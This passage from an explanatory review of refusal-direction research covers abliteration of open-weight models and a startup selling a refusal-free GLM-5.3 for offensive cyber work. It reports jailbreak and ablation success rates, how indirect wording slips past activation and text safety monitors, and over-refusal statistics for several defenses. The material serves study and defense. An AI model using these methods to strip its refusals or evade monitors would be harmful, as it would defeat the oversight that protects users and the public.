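Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of these, so applying the rules takes a lot of judgement. In early October the company took down an altered model whose creator had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found others with similar marketing still online, and the company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment.

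In September 2026, the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *AI安全擔憂之際* that an American startup had begun selling access to a model with its refusals removed. The model is based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and was offered for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other AI systems. The company says it keeps the original's reasoning and coding abilities but still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. At the time, the US government's voluntary framework for safety checks before release did not cover open models, and no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

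### Has the risk changed since 2024?

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights, because people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Theirs was simpler, since it needed no examples of harmful answers and cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they thought this made safeguards only marginally easier to remove. They added that the risk of misuse from the models available then might be fairly low but could become significant in the near future.

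The point about weak models no longer holds, though the one about fine-tuning does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result for one of the two in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities in June matched those of a closed Anthropic model from February.

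Its successor, GLM-5.3, is even stronger. Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The American startup launched its altered version 17 days later, on 31 August, so any safeguards Z.ai added in those two weeks can have delayed the startup only briefly.

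Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 and found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it also helps defenders. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the two government institutes also found that open models were close behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

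These results support concern about powerful open models more than concern about abliteration in particular. If simple techniques get past most of a model's safeguards, removing its refusal direction adds fairly little, but abliteration makes more difference to a model that resists those techniques. In the 2024 HarmBench tests with a system prompt, jailbreak prompts written by people worked on Llama-2 7B only 0.1% of the time, while ablation raised compliance to 22.6%. Without a system prompt, compliance after ablation was 79.9%. Better refusal training would therefore protect an open model against clever prompts, but much less against people who edit its weights.

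People who know the field disagree about how much ready-made altered models matter. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is a different matter. The developer of one removal tool replied that a model without refusals merely answers questions, which doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that the alarm over open-weight models has at least as much to do with competition between AI companies as with safety. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

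Much of this disagreement depends on how many people would misuse an altered model but could not or would not have altered one themselves. Woodward's argument assumes there are many, while the 2024 assessment assumed there were few. The number of tagged models on Hugging Face can't settle this because it measures uploads, not users.

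## Later studies: what the refusal direction represents and how defenders use it

Chat models decline requests for many reasons, but the 2024 experiments treated refusal as one behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate mean difference for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. Four covered requests the model can't carry out, questions that treat it as a person, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions too vague to answer. The last was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

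### One control, several directions

Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the other directions.

To compare the effects of the 11 directions, Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering along almost any of the directions raised both refusal rates together, toward 100%. The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse: some produced moral objections, while others produced a short statement of confusion or a reminder that the model is not human.

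This similarity is not very informative at the steering strengths used in the main comparison, because a model that refuses everything looks the same whichever direction caused it. Weaker steering is a better test. Under weaker steering, the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually but followed the same trade-off. The one exception was in Qwen, where steering along the direction for incomplete questions left both rates at about 50%.

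Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Ablating the general safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the four non-safety categories. On a shared test pool, ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In Gemma, no single-category direction eliminated more than 14%. Ablating the safety direction eliminated only 2 to 14% across the three models. This is hard to reconcile with its reported effect on the safety categories, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

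A simple mathematical model can produce this whole pattern. Suppose each category's direction is c + s, where c is shared by all categories and s is specific to one. If c and the different s vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, any two categories' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If later layers use only c to determine whether the language model refuses, adding any of these directions has the same effect on refusal, while s can change the wording.

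Suppose the average harmless activation is zero and a harmful prompt's activation is c + s. Ablating the direction for the prompt's own category removes all of c. Ablating another category's direction removes only half of c, which may not be enough to stop the refusal. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes all of c for every category, so one vector can control refusal in every category even though no two categories have the same representation.

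Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders in Gemma and Llama. For each category, they looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features recurred across categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few, including features linked to legal disclaimers. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had a much weaker effect. The feature labels are less certain than the overlap, because a language model helped assign them and gave some shared features a harm-related meaning in one dataset and a capability-related meaning in another.

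### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. The objective also penalised changes to answers on harmless prompts. Ablating the resulting directions reduced TruthfulQA accuracy by about 40% less than ablating the mean difference did, so some of the drop comes from the choice of direction.

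They then looked for several vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to bₙ, such that every sum λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These sums form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

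A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 1.5. A harmful prompt at (1, 1) has a sum of 2, so the model refuses it. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal, while adding enough of either coordinate to a harmless prompt causes a refusal. Both coordinates, and every non-negative combination of them, are therefore refusal directions, even though the model uses only one rule.

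Removing one direction can weaken another even when the two are orthogonal. If r · v = 0, removing v from an activation leaves the activation's projection onto r unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute their updates from the edited activation, and those updates may contain less of r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean difference made activations in later layers less aligned with the mean difference. Ablating the mean difference likewise reduced their alignment with the other direction.

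They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together stopped more refusals than ablating the mean difference.

This is good evidence for several separate signals, but the model could still add them up to make one decision, as in the two-coordinate example. The search also trained every direction on the same target answers, which came from models steered or ablated with the original mean difference. Different targets might reveal other directions.

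### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The 2024 contrast could not show whether the refusal direction represents harm in the request or the refusal that follows. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by token position. They computed the harmfulness direction as the mean difference at the last token of the user's request and took the refusal direction from the template tokens between the request and the answer.

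*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model represented the request as harmful. The paper also reports that a model may refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, which would explain some over-refusal.

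The angle between the refusal and harmfulness directions depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, took their most effective refusal directions for this model from close to layer 12. A direction that works well for ablating refusal may therefore come from a layer where it is hard to distinguish from the harmfulness direction.

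The steering evidence has replicated only in part. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, an initial 23% effect disappeared in a repeat experiment with vectors of matched length and a random control.

### Differences between model families

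Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much of a model's moral knowledge affects refusal. Reblitz-Richardson built a moral subspace, a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text, then copied activations from one request to the other in pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts. The table gives the share of the full effect that remained when only the part inside the moral subspace, or only the part along the harmfulness direction, was copied.

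| Model | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal, harmfulness direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend on a narrow harm signal that lies mostly outside the moral subspace, whereas in Llama it depends on broad moral content. Qwen falls in between, but its 19 pairs are too few to be conclusive. Even the OLMo-3 result, from 42 pairs, is tentative, because the confidence interval for the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero. The model also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test, so there was little refusal behaviour to explain.

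These differences may affect what abliteration damages. Ablating the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its refusal direction was more closely aligned with harmfulness than with other moral content, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test this causally. Inserting reasoning text at the start made the model refuse all seven harmless requests in one test and comply with six of ten harmful ones in another. A direction measured before the reasoning starts may therefore miss much of what determines refusal in such models.

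The study also offers evidence on whether safety training reuses an existing direction, as Arditi and colleagues suggested. The same contrast in the OLMo-3 base model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the chat model's refusal direction, about twice the upper range for comparable random directions. The base model therefore has at most a weak precursor. Harmful prompts could still separate from harmless ones along the chat model's direction before chat training, which is what the 2024 experiment measured, but training seems to do more than connect an existing direction to a new response.

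### Transfer across languages

Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating a refusal direction computed from the English prompts raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance typically near or above 90%. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why a direction from one language works in others.

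Models refused harmful requests at different rates across languages, even though the languages shared a refusal direction. Before any ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance to near zero in most languages, but in Gemma the English direction lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

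Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. On a measure where higher scores mean more distinct clusters, Llama scored 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But it scored 0.32 for Yoruba, even though it was far less safe in Yoruba than in German. Poor separation may contribute to the gaps, but this measure doesn't explain which languages are vulnerable. The prompts were also machine translations of English requests, so the results provide little evidence about harms specific to another language or culture.

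### Persona can override refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li tested whether a model's persona affects refusal. They derived a direction by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions to be the opposite, then steered two models along it. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. But only 42% of the steered Llama's outputs actually complied. Another 56% were incoherent or only partly answered the request, so usable harmful answers rose much less than refusals fell.

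The persona and refusal directions had cosine similarities of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so they are not opposites. Removing the persona component restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, which Zhong and Li present as their strongest evidence that persona controls whether a refusal is expressed. However, they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which undid the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona component four layers later restored them to only 49.8%.

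The persona vector seems to take effect over the few layers after the one where it is added. The experiments added it only at a late layer, so they don't show where a persona set by an ordinary prompt influences refusal.

### The harmfulness direction as a monitor

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, a monitor that measures harmfulness directly could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which compares a request's activation with the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests. They report that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a newer version of the classifier from the 2024 tests, across several jailbreak methods, and that it remained effective when an attacker fine-tuned the model.

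In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026), Karne tested how much such monitors add to the model's own refusals. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. On the indirect versions, a reimplementation of Latent Guard caught 66% of the requests the model refused and only 24% of those it answered. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, about half of the answered requests went unflagged.

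Indirect wording lowers the harmfulness signal along with refusal, so the monitor and the model tend to fail on the same requests. This is consistent with the earlier result. Latent Guard can add a lot against some jailbreaks, which suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal high, but it adds much less when a user simply asks less bluntly. Monitors that read only the text were not reliably better, catching between 4% and 55% of the answered requests. Combining two monitors helped little when their combined false-positive rate was limited to the same 1%.

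Retraining helped more. Karne fine-tuned a text monitor, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. The monitor's detection rate rose from 24% to 89% on held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered. But its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%, on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Adding matched harmless examples and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text cut that rate to 4.8%, but the monitor then missed more harmful requests phrased persuasively. Karne did not retrain any monitor that reads activations, and all the requests were single messages in English.

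### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues found in July 2026 that jailbreaks differ in whether they suppress a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. An automated rewording attack did the reverse, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. With persona prompts and the rewording attack, both signals returned once the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to stop it.

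Their method, HARC, fine-tunes the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions and harmless prompts activate neither. If p₁ and p₂ are the activations' cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂),

where m is a target value. This loss does not tie one signal to the other. It raises each one to the target on the same prompts, so that later attacks are less likely to suppress only one. HARC applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the response. Other terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original's.

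The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with two earlier methods that retrain a model's internal representations. Attack success is averaged over four jailbreak methods, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refuses.

| Method | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Over-refusal, Qwen2.5 7B |
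|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC's most impressive result is its low over-refusal, because RepBend stopped more attacks but also refused nearly everything. On a second over-refusal test, HARC did slightly worse than the original Llama (8.1% against 7.4%) and better than the original Qwen. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come partly from the term that preserves predictions on harmless prompts, which the ordinary fine-tuning did not include.

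HARC did much less against requests disguised as code. Their success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, presumably because these prompts produce little harm signal for the training to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test closed models or attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. HARC gives little protection to open-weight models, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it.

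### When unrelated steering weakens safety

Developers may also weaken refusal by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the model, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points.

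In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was strongly correlated with its effect on attack success, with coefficients between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks easier. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, did not show this relationship. False refusals moved in the opposite direction from attack success. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector that weakened safety also reduced false refusals, while a vector aligned with refusal sharply increased them.

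Removing the refusal component from a steering vector before using it reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with one refusal direction is therefore a good warning sign but explains only part of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the edited vector may still overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the component they removed. Either explanation would fit the findings of Wollschläger and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested only vectors built from pairs of multiple-choice answers, so the size of the problem for other steering methods is unknown. A developer who steers a deployed model would still need to retest its refusals, even if the vector is at right angles to the refusal direction.
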